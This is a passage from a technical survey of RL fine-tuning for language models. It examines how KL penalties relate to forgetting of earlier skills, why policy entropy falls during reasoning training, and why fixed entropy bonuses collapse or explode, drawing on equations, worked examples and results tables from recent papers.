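| 2 billion | 50.1% | 35.0% | 43.9% |
| 4 billion | 59.5% | 44.9% | 53.1% |
| 8 billion | 59.7% | 51.0% | 55.0% |

Models trained with GRPO forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning at every size, as in *RL's Razor*, but they still lost 5 to 6 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found milder forgetting because they used older or narrower tasks. They also say *RL's Razor* attributes part of the effect to KL regularisation, although the language-model runs in that paper had no KL penalty.

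They ran GRPO with a KL penalty on models of two sizes and concluded that the penalty hindered learning without reliably improving final accuracy. In their results, it also reduced forgetting. In the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the five tasks fell from 59.3% just after each task to 48.5% at the end without the penalty, and from 58.7% to 52.2% with it. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it fell from 55.9% to 44.3% without the penalty and from 48.8% to 42.3% with it. The penalty reduced the drop to 6.5 points in both models, from 10.8 in the larger and 11.6 in the smaller, but the smaller model learned so much less with the penalty that it still finished lower than without it.

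Luo and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to where the software measures drift. A standard penalty compares the models on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on their behaviour on old prompts. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that

$$\text{loss on the old task}\le\sqrt{\frac{H\,D_{\text{old}}}{2}}$$

where $H$ is the maximum response length and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average forward KL per token on the old task. With 1,000 tokens, a drift of 0.00002 nats per token guarantees a loss of at most 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Low drift on new prompts provides no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

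Other evidence linking drift to forgetting is mixed. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared a supervised run with one in which a student model learned from a teacher on the student's own text. Drift was almost identical in the two runs, by a measure other than KL, but the supervised run retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other retained 95%. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL divergence grew during fine-tuning on school mathematics, though larger models lost less. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relation between KL and forgetting in a proof, so it adds no independent evidence.

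Supervised fine-tuning may also cause forgetting by teaching the style of its examples. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analysed a simple linear classifier and found that fitting the style of correct examples can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients avoids this shift if the classifier starts with no preference between styles.

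### Few weights appear to change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or related preference training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% changed that little.

Most weights stayed unchanged even in the three models trained without a KL penalty. The unchanged shares were 76.9%, 77.0% and 86.5%, well within the range for the penalised models. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the penalty had little influence and that so few weights changed probably mainly because the models were trained on text close to what the policy already generates.

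Rounding may also explain why many weights don't change. Many pipelines store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent values near 0.02 only in steps of about 0.00012, so a change of 0.00005 to such a weight can be lost. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the model performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, the share of unchanged weights also depended on the learning rate. It was about 85% to 90% at the lower rate and 52% to 60% at the higher one, whether or not training was on-policy.

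The count of unchanged weights is therefore better evidence of small steps than of preserved behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes across nearly all layers, and a small change to many weights can alter a model's output considerably. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the share of unchanged weights fell as reinforcement learning continued, so a short run may make a method look more restrained than a longer run would.

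### Unpenalised runs that lost earlier skills

*APO* reported faster gains in reasoning without a KL penalty, but they did not last. Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained without the penalty scored higher on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, for most of training. Its score then began to fall, while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model also did better on general benchmarks, and its scores fluctuated less during training. The paper attributes the late decline in reasoning to forgetting as well.

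Its remedy weakens the KL penalty on correct answers to difficult problems. If one of eight responses is wrong, the penalty coefficient for the correct ones is about 91% of its usual value, and if seven are wrong, the coefficient for the correct one is about 29%. The final model improved from 57.8% to 66.2% on MathVista and from 54.1% to 61.3% on MMStar, a general benchmark. Training also penalised long wrong answers, so the adjusted KL penalty may not explain all of the gain.

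*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported far worse forgetting. Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics and then on general conversation, with a reward model scoring the conversations. Without a KL term, the smallest model's average mathematics score fell from 45.9% to 4.1% over 800 steps of conversation training, even though the learning rate was only 0.000001. The lack of a fixed maximum reward may have contributed, because training could keep raising the reward after the model reached a correct answer.

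The paper proposes a KL term called CoKL, which compares the two models' correct responses only:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+})$$

The plus sign means that wrong responses have been removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The term is zero whenever the policy keeps the reference model's ratios between the probabilities of correct responses, whatever its pass rate. An ordinary KL penalty also discourages an increase in the pass rate.

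The software applied this term, and the ordinary KL terms it was compared with, to a separate batch of old mathematics prompts and not to the conversations. The table gives the average mathematics scores after conversation training.

| Model size | Before conversation training | No KL term | Reverse KL, β = 0.001 | Forward KL, β = 1 | CoKL, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.9% | 4.1% | 34.4% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
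| 1.7 billion | 58.6% | 35.0% | 41.2% | 52.1% | 52.5% |
| 4 billion | 69.8% | 56.0% | 23.6% | 62.3% | 62.2% |

CoKL preserved about as much mathematical ability as forward KL and scored somewhat higher on conversation. The largest model did worse at both mathematics and conversation with reverse KL than with no KL term. The reverse KL coefficient came from a search on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and may not have suited the largest one.

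The paper tests CoKL with β values of 0.1, 1 and 10 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. At 10 the model learned less about conversation, and at 0.1 it forgot more mathematics. These coefficients are not comparable with the 0.001 common in reasoning runs, because CoKL uses a different divergence on a different set of prompts.

Much of CoKL's benefit came from training on old problems. Part of its loss trains the policy on correct solutions that the reference model wrote before conversation training. With the full loss, the 1.7-billion-parameter model avoided about 75% of the forgetting seen without a KL term, but only 4% without the part that uses stored solutions. These results support revisiting old tasks more clearly than they support adding a KL penalty to the new task.

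### When on-policy training keeps old behaviour

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model that produces an old behaviour with probability $w$ and a new one otherwise. In the simplest case, the two behaviours never produce the same output and the model already reproduces both exactly, so training can change only $w$.

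Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone then minimises

$$\log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

This loss is 0.69 when $w$ is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.1, and zero only when the old behaviour is gone. Keeping the old behaviour does not reduce the loss on any of the new examples.

The on-policy objective in the analysis instead minimises the reverse KL to a target in which the old behaviour has a share $a$:

$$w\log\frac{w}{a}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-a}$$

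The objective is minimized at $w=a$, so the model keeps the old behaviour in the intended proportion. When the old and new behaviours overlap slightly, training can also distort the old one, but this distortion shrinks exponentially as the two become more distinct.

The protection from on-policy training depends on a target distribution that includes the old behaviour. A KL penalty can supply one through the reference model, but a reward alone doesn't. If the new behaviour earns 1 and the old one 0, the best unpenalised policy drops the old behaviour even though training is on-policy. A weak penalty barely helps, since at β = 0.001 the optimal policy's odds of the new behaviour are $e^{1000}$ times the reference model's. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan found a similar collapse in a recent reward-based method when its KL term was too weak.

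Even with the right target, sampling can miss a rare behaviour. If the old behaviour has a probability of 1%, about 53% of batches of 64 responses contain no example of it. Mixing in examples of the old behaviour, weighted to correct for their extra frequency, prevents it from being repeatedly left out of training.

### Testing whether the penalty limits drift

Suppose a run at β = 0.001 ends 3 nats from its reference model. If an otherwise identical run at β = 0 also ends at about 3 nats, the low drift came from the other restraints. If the second run ends at 30 nats, the penalty kept the first run's drift low.

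The run without a KL penalty still needs a frozen copy of the original model, but only to measure divergence. Researchers should measure that divergence on both old and new prompts, test earlier skills, and compare the runs at equal accuracy on the new task.

A third run with no penalty (β = 0) and a learning rate low enough to end at the same divergence as the penalised run would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of slower training. If this run learns the new task as well as the penalised run and keeps as many earlier skills, the penalty has no advantage over a lower learning rate.

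## Why entropy falls during reasoning training

Entropy usually falls during reasoning training because training tends to reward tokens the model already favours. Part of the fall is a normal result of learning, since a model that has found the right answer gives less probability to others. But entropy also falls when training eliminates alternative correct solutions or makes the model more confident in its mistakes.

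### The covariance behind the fall

A language model computes a logit $z_a$ for every token $a$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Raising one logit raises that token's probability and scales down all the others. Differentiating the entropy $H$ with this in mind gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}=-\pi(a)\,\big(\log\pi(a)+H\big)$$

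The average of $\log\pi$ is $-H$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above or below the average. For a small update that changes each logit by $\Delta z_a$, the change in entropy is roughly the sum of these slopes times the changes:

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a)+H\big)\Delta z_a=-\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(\log\pi,\ \Delta z\big)$$

A natural gradient step of size $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta$ times the token's advantage $A(a)$, so

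$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ A(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls if likely tokens have high advantages and rises if unlikely tokens do. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this result and a version for ordinary policy gradients, in which $\pi(a)A(a)$ replaces $A(a)$.

In the three-token example, the reference model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and its entropy is 1.030 nats. Suppose that only one token earns a reward of 1 and that the step size is 0.1. If that token is "yes", the average reward is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The log-probabilities differ from their average by +0.336, −0.174 and −0.580. The covariance is then

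$$0.5(0.336)(0.5)+0.3(-0.174)(-0.5)+0.2(-0.580)(-0.5)=0.168$$

and the formula predicts a fall of 0.017 nats.

| Rewarded token | Covariance | Predicted change in entropy | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" (0.50) | +0.168 | −0.017 | −0.018 |
| "no" (0.30) | −0.052 | +0.005 | +0.004 |
| "maybe" (0.20) | −0.116 | +0.012 | +0.011 |

Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.36 here, and increases entropy if it is below.

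Rewarding a rare token increases entropy only at first. If training keeps rewarding "maybe" alone, entropy rises to 1.078 nats as the token's probability grows from 20% to 34%. Beyond 34%, further reward lowers entropy towards zero. Any token that training rewards consistently becomes likely, so discovering rare solutions delays the fall in entropy but doesn't prevent it.

### How well the formula describes real training

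Cui and colleagues tested the ordinary-gradient formula by training Qwen2.5-7B on-policy with GRPO. They treated each whole response as one action and calculated the covariance within each group of responses. Over training, the covariance curve closely resembled the curve of the fall in entropy at each step. The covariance was large early on, then declined but stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy prompts, where the model's preferred responses were more often correct.

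Even strictly on-policy training therefore lowers entropy when the starting model is good at the task. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a more general formula, which allows an update for one token to affect others through shared weights. The simple version assumes that each token has its own adjustable logit.

The tokens that push entropy up almost cancel out those that push it down. Cui and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the covariance at the first training step. The average was only 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. Because the two sides are so close, a modest change to the training method can decide whether entropy falls or rises.

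However, these token-level figures poorly predict where entropy changes. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates with measured changes in three models and found correlations between about 0 and 0.05. The paper's own formula, which uses the entropy at each token's position, achieved correlations of 0.39 to 0.42.

This happens because the estimate compares a token's log-probability with the average over the whole batch. Suppose this average is −0.3 because most positions have an obvious next token. "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.69, so it counts as unlikely and, by this estimate, rewarding it raises entropy. But "yes" is the most likely token at its position, so rewarding it lowers entropy.

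The formula also doesn't account for how entropy changes under random rewards. If a coin flip decides each reward, advantages are unrelated to token probabilities, so the covariance averages zero and entropy should stay constant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that it fell anyway. They attribute this mainly to clipping, which the formula leaves out. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the usual upper limit at 0.012, so clipping often limits increases that would have spread probability more evenly across tokens.

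### A law linking score to entropy

Cui and colleagues also looked for a relation between entropy and test scores. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. The last two thirds of training added less than 7% of the gain.

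In every run, a curve with two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$, described the relation between the validation score $R$ and entropy:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

For example, with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, the score is 24% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 38% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. The score at zero entropy, $b-a$, is the highest possible under this law, because entropy cannot fall below zero.

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict the next 200. The predicted final scores were typically off by 0.5 percentage points for mathematics and 1.9 for programming. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, so Cui and colleagues concluded that the curve's constants reflect the model and its training data.

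The formula takes entropy as an input, so predicting the score at a later step requires either that step's entropy or an assumption that entropy will reach zero. The close fit also doesn't show that the fall in entropy causes the improvement, since two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will often fit a simple curve. Cui and colleagues say that the law may not be universal, because studies with other models or off-policy data had found different patterns.

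Later experiments showed that the ceiling does not apply when training keeps entropy from falling. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable entropy bonus that kept entropy near its starting value of 0.37 nats. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, although the law predicts little improvement when entropy hardly changes. Plain GRPO reached 31.4%, with entropy falling to 0.018 nats.

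The law also predicts that scores rise whenever entropy falls, so the rank correlation between the two should be −1. Jin and colleagues measured −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but +0.42 on AIME 2024 and +0.63 on a test of instruction following. On the other four benchmarks, the correlation was within 0.15 of zero.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. The runs had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the one with larger batches scored much higher on other benchmarks at every stage. A formula that predicts scores from entropy would therefore need constants that depend on batch size as well as on the model and data.

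Within a typical run, the score rises as entropy falls, but this relation can reverse when comparing different runs. Petrenko and colleagues found that checkpoints that had accumulated more entropy during training tended to score higher, and that this total was more informative than the final entropy. Both patterns are possible if learning lowers entropy but losing it too early limits what the model can still learn.

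### Correct responses and mastered tokens

Several experiments have tried to find which updates lower entropy by training without some of them. Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and it finished with an entropy of 0.015 nats. Another model, trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, finished with 0.88 nats. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast.

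Jin and colleagues conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of the fall in entropy. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of every alternative. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so in their account these updates mostly make likely tokens even likelier. Negative advantages have the opposite effect.

But this account omits the size of each update. A rare token is sampled less often, but its logit moves further when it is. If every sample received the same positive advantage, the two effects would cancel exactly on average. Correct and wrong responses also move the logits in the same direction on average when training is on-policy. In the example where only "yes" is correct, half of the ordinary gradient comes from rewarded samples of "yes" and half from penalised samples of "no" and "maybe". Both halves change the three logits by the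 same amounts, so each would lower entropy equally.

The large difference between the two experiments must therefore come from something this average leaves out, such as finite samples, large steps, clipping or updates on old responses. Feedback between batches probably contributes, because a token that happens to be oversampled becomes more common in the next batch after a positive update and less common after a negative one.

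In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose, more narrowly, that entropy falls because the model trains on tokens in correct responses that it already predicts with a probability of at least 99%. They trained three Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters, both including these tokens in training and excluding them. Entropy gradually fell when they included the tokens and rose when they excluded them.

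Each mastered token has little effect on its own. When one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, rewarding a sample of the first lowers entropy less than a hundredth as much as rewarding a sample of "yes" does in the three-token example. The combined effect of mastered tokens depends on how many there are, and a long response can contain thousands.

The experiment shows that these updates can affect whether entropy falls, but not that they caused the original fall. Du and colleagues left mastered tokens out of training only in correct responses. The same tokens in wrong responses stayed in training, where each penalised sample made the model slightly less certain. Normally the two sets of updates largely offset each other, so removing one would raise entropy even if mastered tokens as a whole had no net effect on it. A run that left mastered tokens out of both correct and wrong responses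 would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Several updates from one batch

The number of gradient steps per batch had a much clearer effect in experiments by He and colleagues. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on batches of 64 prompts with 16 responses each, without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. With one step per batch, which keeps training on-policy, entropy declined gradually. With two or four steps, it dropped to very small values within a few batches, and test scores stopped improving consistently. The one-step run improved more slowly at first but ended with higher test scores.

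He and colleagues got the extra steps by splitting the batch into smaller parts or by going through the whole batch several times. Both methods sped up the collapse. Smaller parts also make each gradient noisier, so to test the effect of noise separately, the researchers ran on-policy training with batches of only 32 and 16 prompts. Entropy did not collapse in those runs, which suggests that using old responses caused the collapse, rather than the noise.

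More varied samples made little difference to how fast entropy fell. On-policy runs with 16, 32 or 64 prompts per batch had similar entropy curves, as did runs with 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. In off-policy training with four steps per batch, entropy collapsed just as fast, or slightly faster, when the batch grew from 64 to 256 prompts.

Taking four steps per batch also means four times as many updates by any given point, so the extra updates explain some of the speed-up. They can't explain all of it, because the on-policy run continued for 2,700 steps without a comparable collapse.

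Jin and colleagues also varied the number of steps and found a different effect on scores. The table gives final entropy and average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Steps per batch | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

Entropy fell to less than a sixth of its on-policy value, but accuracy didn't fall. The only decline was in the share of problems solved at least once. He et al. did see lower accuracy, possibly because they started from a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning and trained it for longer.

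Extra steps don't always lower entropy. When Jin and colleagues loosened the upper clipping limit so that entropy rose during training, extra steps made it rise faster. Extra steps seem to speed up whichever change in entropy is already under way.

The range of training problems affected entropy more than batch size did. Jin and colleagues found that entropy ended lower when they trained on fewer problems, and usually lower still when the problems were similar. Accuracy fell less than entropy did, and a model trained on 616 problems was about as accurate as one trained on roughly 17,000.

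### Useful certainty, lost exploration and overconfidence

A model must lose some entropy to become accurate. If only "yes" is correct in the three-token example, a perfectly accurate policy has an entropy of zero. If "yes" and "no" are both correct, the policy can drop "maybe" and keep the other two in their original 5:3 ratio, which lowers entropy from 1.03 to 0.66 nats. Any further fall makes one of the correct answers less likely without improving accuracy.

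By the same comparison, in Dymetman's 27-sequence experiment, only about a third of the fall in entropy was needed to discard the wrong sequences. This calculation isn't possible for a large language model because no one can list all its correct responses.

Repeated sampling gives an indirect measure. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model had an average accuracy of 20.4% on the mathematics benchmarks and solved 68.4% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. After training on zero and positive advantages only, its average accuracy rose to 42.3%, but the share of problems solved at least once was 67.7%. The model had become much more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it did not solve more problems overall. On-policy GRPO raised average accuracy to 44.1% and the share solved at least once to 74.4%, although the model's entropy also fell by about two thirds.

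High entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration. The run with only zero and negative advantages kept the highest entropy in the study, but the share of programming and instruction-following tasks it solved at least once fell from 55.3% to 44.3%. The share for on-policy GRPO was 53.2%. *What Broke & Why* describes a similar run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated.

Overconfidence is a separate problem that entropy alone can't detect. A policy that gives the right answer a probability of 95% has the same entropy as one that gives that probability to a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues therefore compared the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, the model generally gave correct responses higher probabilities. GRPO raised the probabilities of both kinds and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to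 whether it was right.

The gap between correct and incorrect responses narrowed more in runs where entropy fell further, including one that rewarded low entropy. The narrowing also suggests why the early fall in entropy may be less harmful than the later one. Cui and colleagues interpret the high covariance at the start as a sign that the model's confidence is well founded, so reinforcing its preferred responses mostly reinforces correct ones. As the gap narrows, confidence becomes a weaker reason to favour one response over another.

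## Why a fixed entropy bonus does too little or too much

A fixed entropy coefficient tends to be either too small, so that entropy collapses much as it would without the bonus, or too large, so that entropy eventually explodes and the model outputs noise. The range of coefficients that avoids both failures can be narrow, and it shifts with the training data, response length and number of updates.

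He et al. tried five entropy bonus coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already completed one stage of reasoning training. They allowed responses of up to about 16,000 tokens and used no KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. With 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model failed, sooner at larger coefficients. If any value worked for this setup, it lay between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

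He and colleagues also ran two experiments at α = 0.001 that differed only in the math problems used for training. Entropy fell steadily on one dataset and rose steadily on the other. They did not identify which property of the data caused the difference. It may be difficulty, because the reward lowers entropy faster when the model's preferred tokens are usually right. The same bonus could then be too weak for easy problems and too strong for hard ones.

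Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, found different limits for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with responses of up to 3,072 tokens. With a bonus coefficient of α = 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40. At 0.001, the bonus barely slowed the usual fall in entropy.

Jiang and colleagues compared the original and exploded models on a competition problem. The original model put nearly all its probability for the first token on a few sensible words. The exploded model spread that probability almost uniformly over the whole vocabulary and wrote meaningless strings. Its entropy was high at almost every position, whereas the original model's was high at only a few, often at words such as "To" or "Then" that open a step of reasoning.

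### Where the bonus moves probability

The bonus changes each token's logit in proportion to the slope of the entropy, $-\pi(a)\,(\log\pi(a)+H)$. Suppose one good token has a probability of 99% and 150,000 other tokens share the remaining 1% equally. The entropy is 0.175 nats, and the slopes are as follows.

| Token | Probability | Slope of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The good token | 99% | −0.163 |
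| Each other token | 0.0000067% | +0.0000011 |
| All 150,000 others together | 1% | +0.163 |

The bonus moves probability from the one good token to the 150,000 others in the tail of the distribution. Each tail token gains almost nothing, but their combined gain equals the probability taken from the good token.

A model can gain much more entropy from noise than from a choice between sensible continuations. Two equally likely good tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and ten give 2.3. A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens gives 11.9.

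In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also attribute the instability to the tail. They report that fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary typically have a probability above one in a million. They measure the tail's influence by summing $|1+\log\pi(a)|$ over all tail tokens, which gives about 2.3 million in the example above.

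This figure greatly overstates the force on the logits, which totals only 0.163 for the tail, because the softmax multiplies each token's contribution by its tiny probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure omits this step. The measure also doubles when the vocabulary doubles, whereas the balance between the bonus and the reward depends only on the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

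### Why doubling the coefficient can be enough

A short calculation shows how sharply that balance can tip. Suppose that one token is right and $N$ equally likely tail tokens are wrong. Let $m$ be the tail's total probability, and let $c$ be the cost of a tail token, meaning the amount by which it lowers the response's chance of passing. On average, the reward raises the right token's logit in proportion to $m(1-m)c$. The bonus lowers it in proportion to

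$$\alpha\,m(1-m)\left[\ln N+\ln\frac{1-m}{m}\right]$$

The two forces are equal when

$$\frac{m}{1-m}=N\,e^{-c/\alpha}$$

The exponential makes this balance very sensitive to α. The results below assume 150,000 tail tokens and $c=0.02$ (2 percentage points).

| Entropy coefficient α | Chance of a tail token at balance |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Less than one in a trillion |
| 0.001 | 0.03% |
| 0.0015 | 20% |
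| 0.002 | 87% |

The tail ends up with more than half the probability wherever a tail token lowers the expected reward by less than $\alpha\ln N$. This threshold is 1.2 percentage points at α = 0.001 and 12 at α = 0.01. A long response probably contains many positions where an odd token does little harm, such as in a sentence that restates the problem, and odd tokens can become common there first.

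GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which at least doubles the reward's weight when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The coefficients in the table would therefore be at least twice as large under GRPO. Real training also uses noisy gradients and shared weights, so the calculation explains why the range is narrow better than it explains exactly where the range lies.

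A large vocabulary also makes the largest safe coefficient about five times smaller. With only ten wrong alternatives and the same loss of reward for choosing one, the tail takes over at α = 0.0087 instead of 0.0017.

### How length adds to the problem

Even a rare tail token can affect many long responses. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being bad, 90% of responses of 1,000 tokens contain no bad token, but only 37% of responses of 10,000 tokens do. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, base their explanation on this calculation. For a chance $\epsilon$ of a bad token at each of $T$ steps, the share of untouched responses is

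$$(1-\epsilon)^T$$

The formula gives the worst case, in which every bad token ruins the response, but a model can often recover from an odd word. If only one bad token in ten ruins a response, about 10% of the 10,000-token responses are ruined.

As bad tokens become more common, the reward also penalizes each additional one less. If other errors already ruin 63% of responses, one more fatal token lowers the pass rate by only 37 percentage points instead of 100. This reduces $c$, so the balance allows more tail tokens, which lower the pass rate further. Once every response fails, the reward no longer counteracts the bonus, which pushes the policy towards uniform noise. Jiang and colleagues describe another possible chain reaction, in which an odd token makes the model less certain about the next one.

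The objective can score random text higher than a correct answer. As with the KL penalty, the entropy bonus is summed over all tokens, while the reward is given once for the whole response. At α = 0.0001, a uniformly random response of 1,000 tokens, with an entropy of 11.9 per token, gets a bonus of 0.0001 × 1,000 × 11.9 = 1.19, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. At 16,000 tokens the bonus is 19.

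Noise could therefore score higher than a perfect answer even at the smallest coefficient that He and colleagues tested. Their policy still moved towards near-certainty, because the gradient near a confident policy led away from noise. So any stable level of entropy between these extremes is a local balance that training must not leave, and the best policy under the full objective may be useless.

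### What the theories and experiments on length support

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derived an upper bound on the reward that a policy loses relative to the best possible policy. In simpler notation, it is

$$\text{lost reward}\le\frac{g^2}{2\alpha C}+\alpha\,(T\ln V-\ln M)$$

where $g$ is the size of the remaining gradient, $T$ the maximum response length, $V$ the vocabulary size and $M$ the number of optimal responses. $C$ depends on the policy. The first term shrinks as α grows, which is the benefit of the bonus. The second term grows with α, with length and with the rarity of good responses.

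The bound shows the direction of these effects but cannot be used to choose a safe coefficient. With α = 0.002, a limit of 3,072 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and one optimal response, the second term is 73, but a reward of at most 1 can never fall short by that much. The first term can also be very large because $C$ includes the smallest probability that the policy gives any token.

Shen tested the idea on a single choice among 100,000 actions. Between one and 15 of them earned a reward of 1, another 500 earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. The ordinary bonus helped when there were ten or 15 best actions but not when there were five or one. The starting policy had an entropy of about 11 nats out of a possible 11.5, whereas a confident language model has low entropy. The experiment supports the claim that the bonus helps less when good actions are rare, but it doesn't show how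 a confident model's output becomes random.

Huang and colleagues tested length more directly by varying the maximum response length while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems and on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an equation with a given result.

| Task | Maximum length | Effect of the bonus on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 512 tokens | Gains at α = 0.0001 and 0.001 |
| MATH | 4,096 tokens or more | Losses at every α tested |
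| Countdown | 32 tokens | Gains at α = 0.0001 and 0.001; a loss of 30.0 points at 0.01 |
| Countdown | 512 tokens | No gain even at α = 0.0001; a loss of 64.1 points at 0.01 |

Without a bonus, Countdown accuracy at a 512-token limit was 64.1%, so the largest coefficient eliminated almost all of it. The pattern fits the theory that longer responses tolerate less noise. However, a higher limit allows longer responses but doesn't require them, so response length may have changed much less than the limit.

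Bad tokens at test time cannot directly explain the milder losses. Huang and colleagues tested by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, which excludes a small tail of unlikely ones. The harm must have arisen in training, where the sampler could draw any token. An unlikely token could make good reasoning end in a failed response, which would give the policy a misleading reward.

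### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

A common remedy is to calculate the entropy over a smaller set of tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The bonus then encourages variety within that set and does not directly raise the probability of any token outside it.

Huang and colleagues' method, Trust Region Entropy (TRE), limits its entropy bonus to either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. In the example with one token at 99%, the 99% version includes only that token, so the bonus switches off. The two-token version always promotes a second choice, even where only one is sensible. On Countdown, the two-token version made the policy unstable for a time, and the average probability of the top token fell to about 0.67. With the 99% version, the disturbance was smaller and the policy recovered quickly.

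TRE also multiplies the restricted entropy by a factor that brings it back to the scale of full-vocabulary entropy. When the entropy is restricted to two tokens, the factor is about 17, so a coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.017. TRE's gains could therefore come partly from a stronger bonus, which the restriction makes safer to use.

Shen's method, AEnt, removes far fewer tokens. In most of its language-model runs, it drops the least likely 33% of the vocabulary, which leaves about 100,000 tokens. This lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats, so unlikely tokens should affect AEnt nearly as much as they affect an ordinary bonus. AEnt also adjusts the coefficient during training.

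Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, restricts the bonus to likely tokens and applies it only at the positions in each response where entropy is highest. It also aims for a target entropy, set at the model's starting value, instead of maximising entropy.

The table compares average accuracy with no bonus, a fixed bonus over the whole vocabulary, and a restricted bonus. The TRE results are for the 99% version.

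| Work | Model and test | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six benchmarks | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Shen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, six benchmarks | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six benchmarks | 51.4% | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five benchmarks | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
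| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
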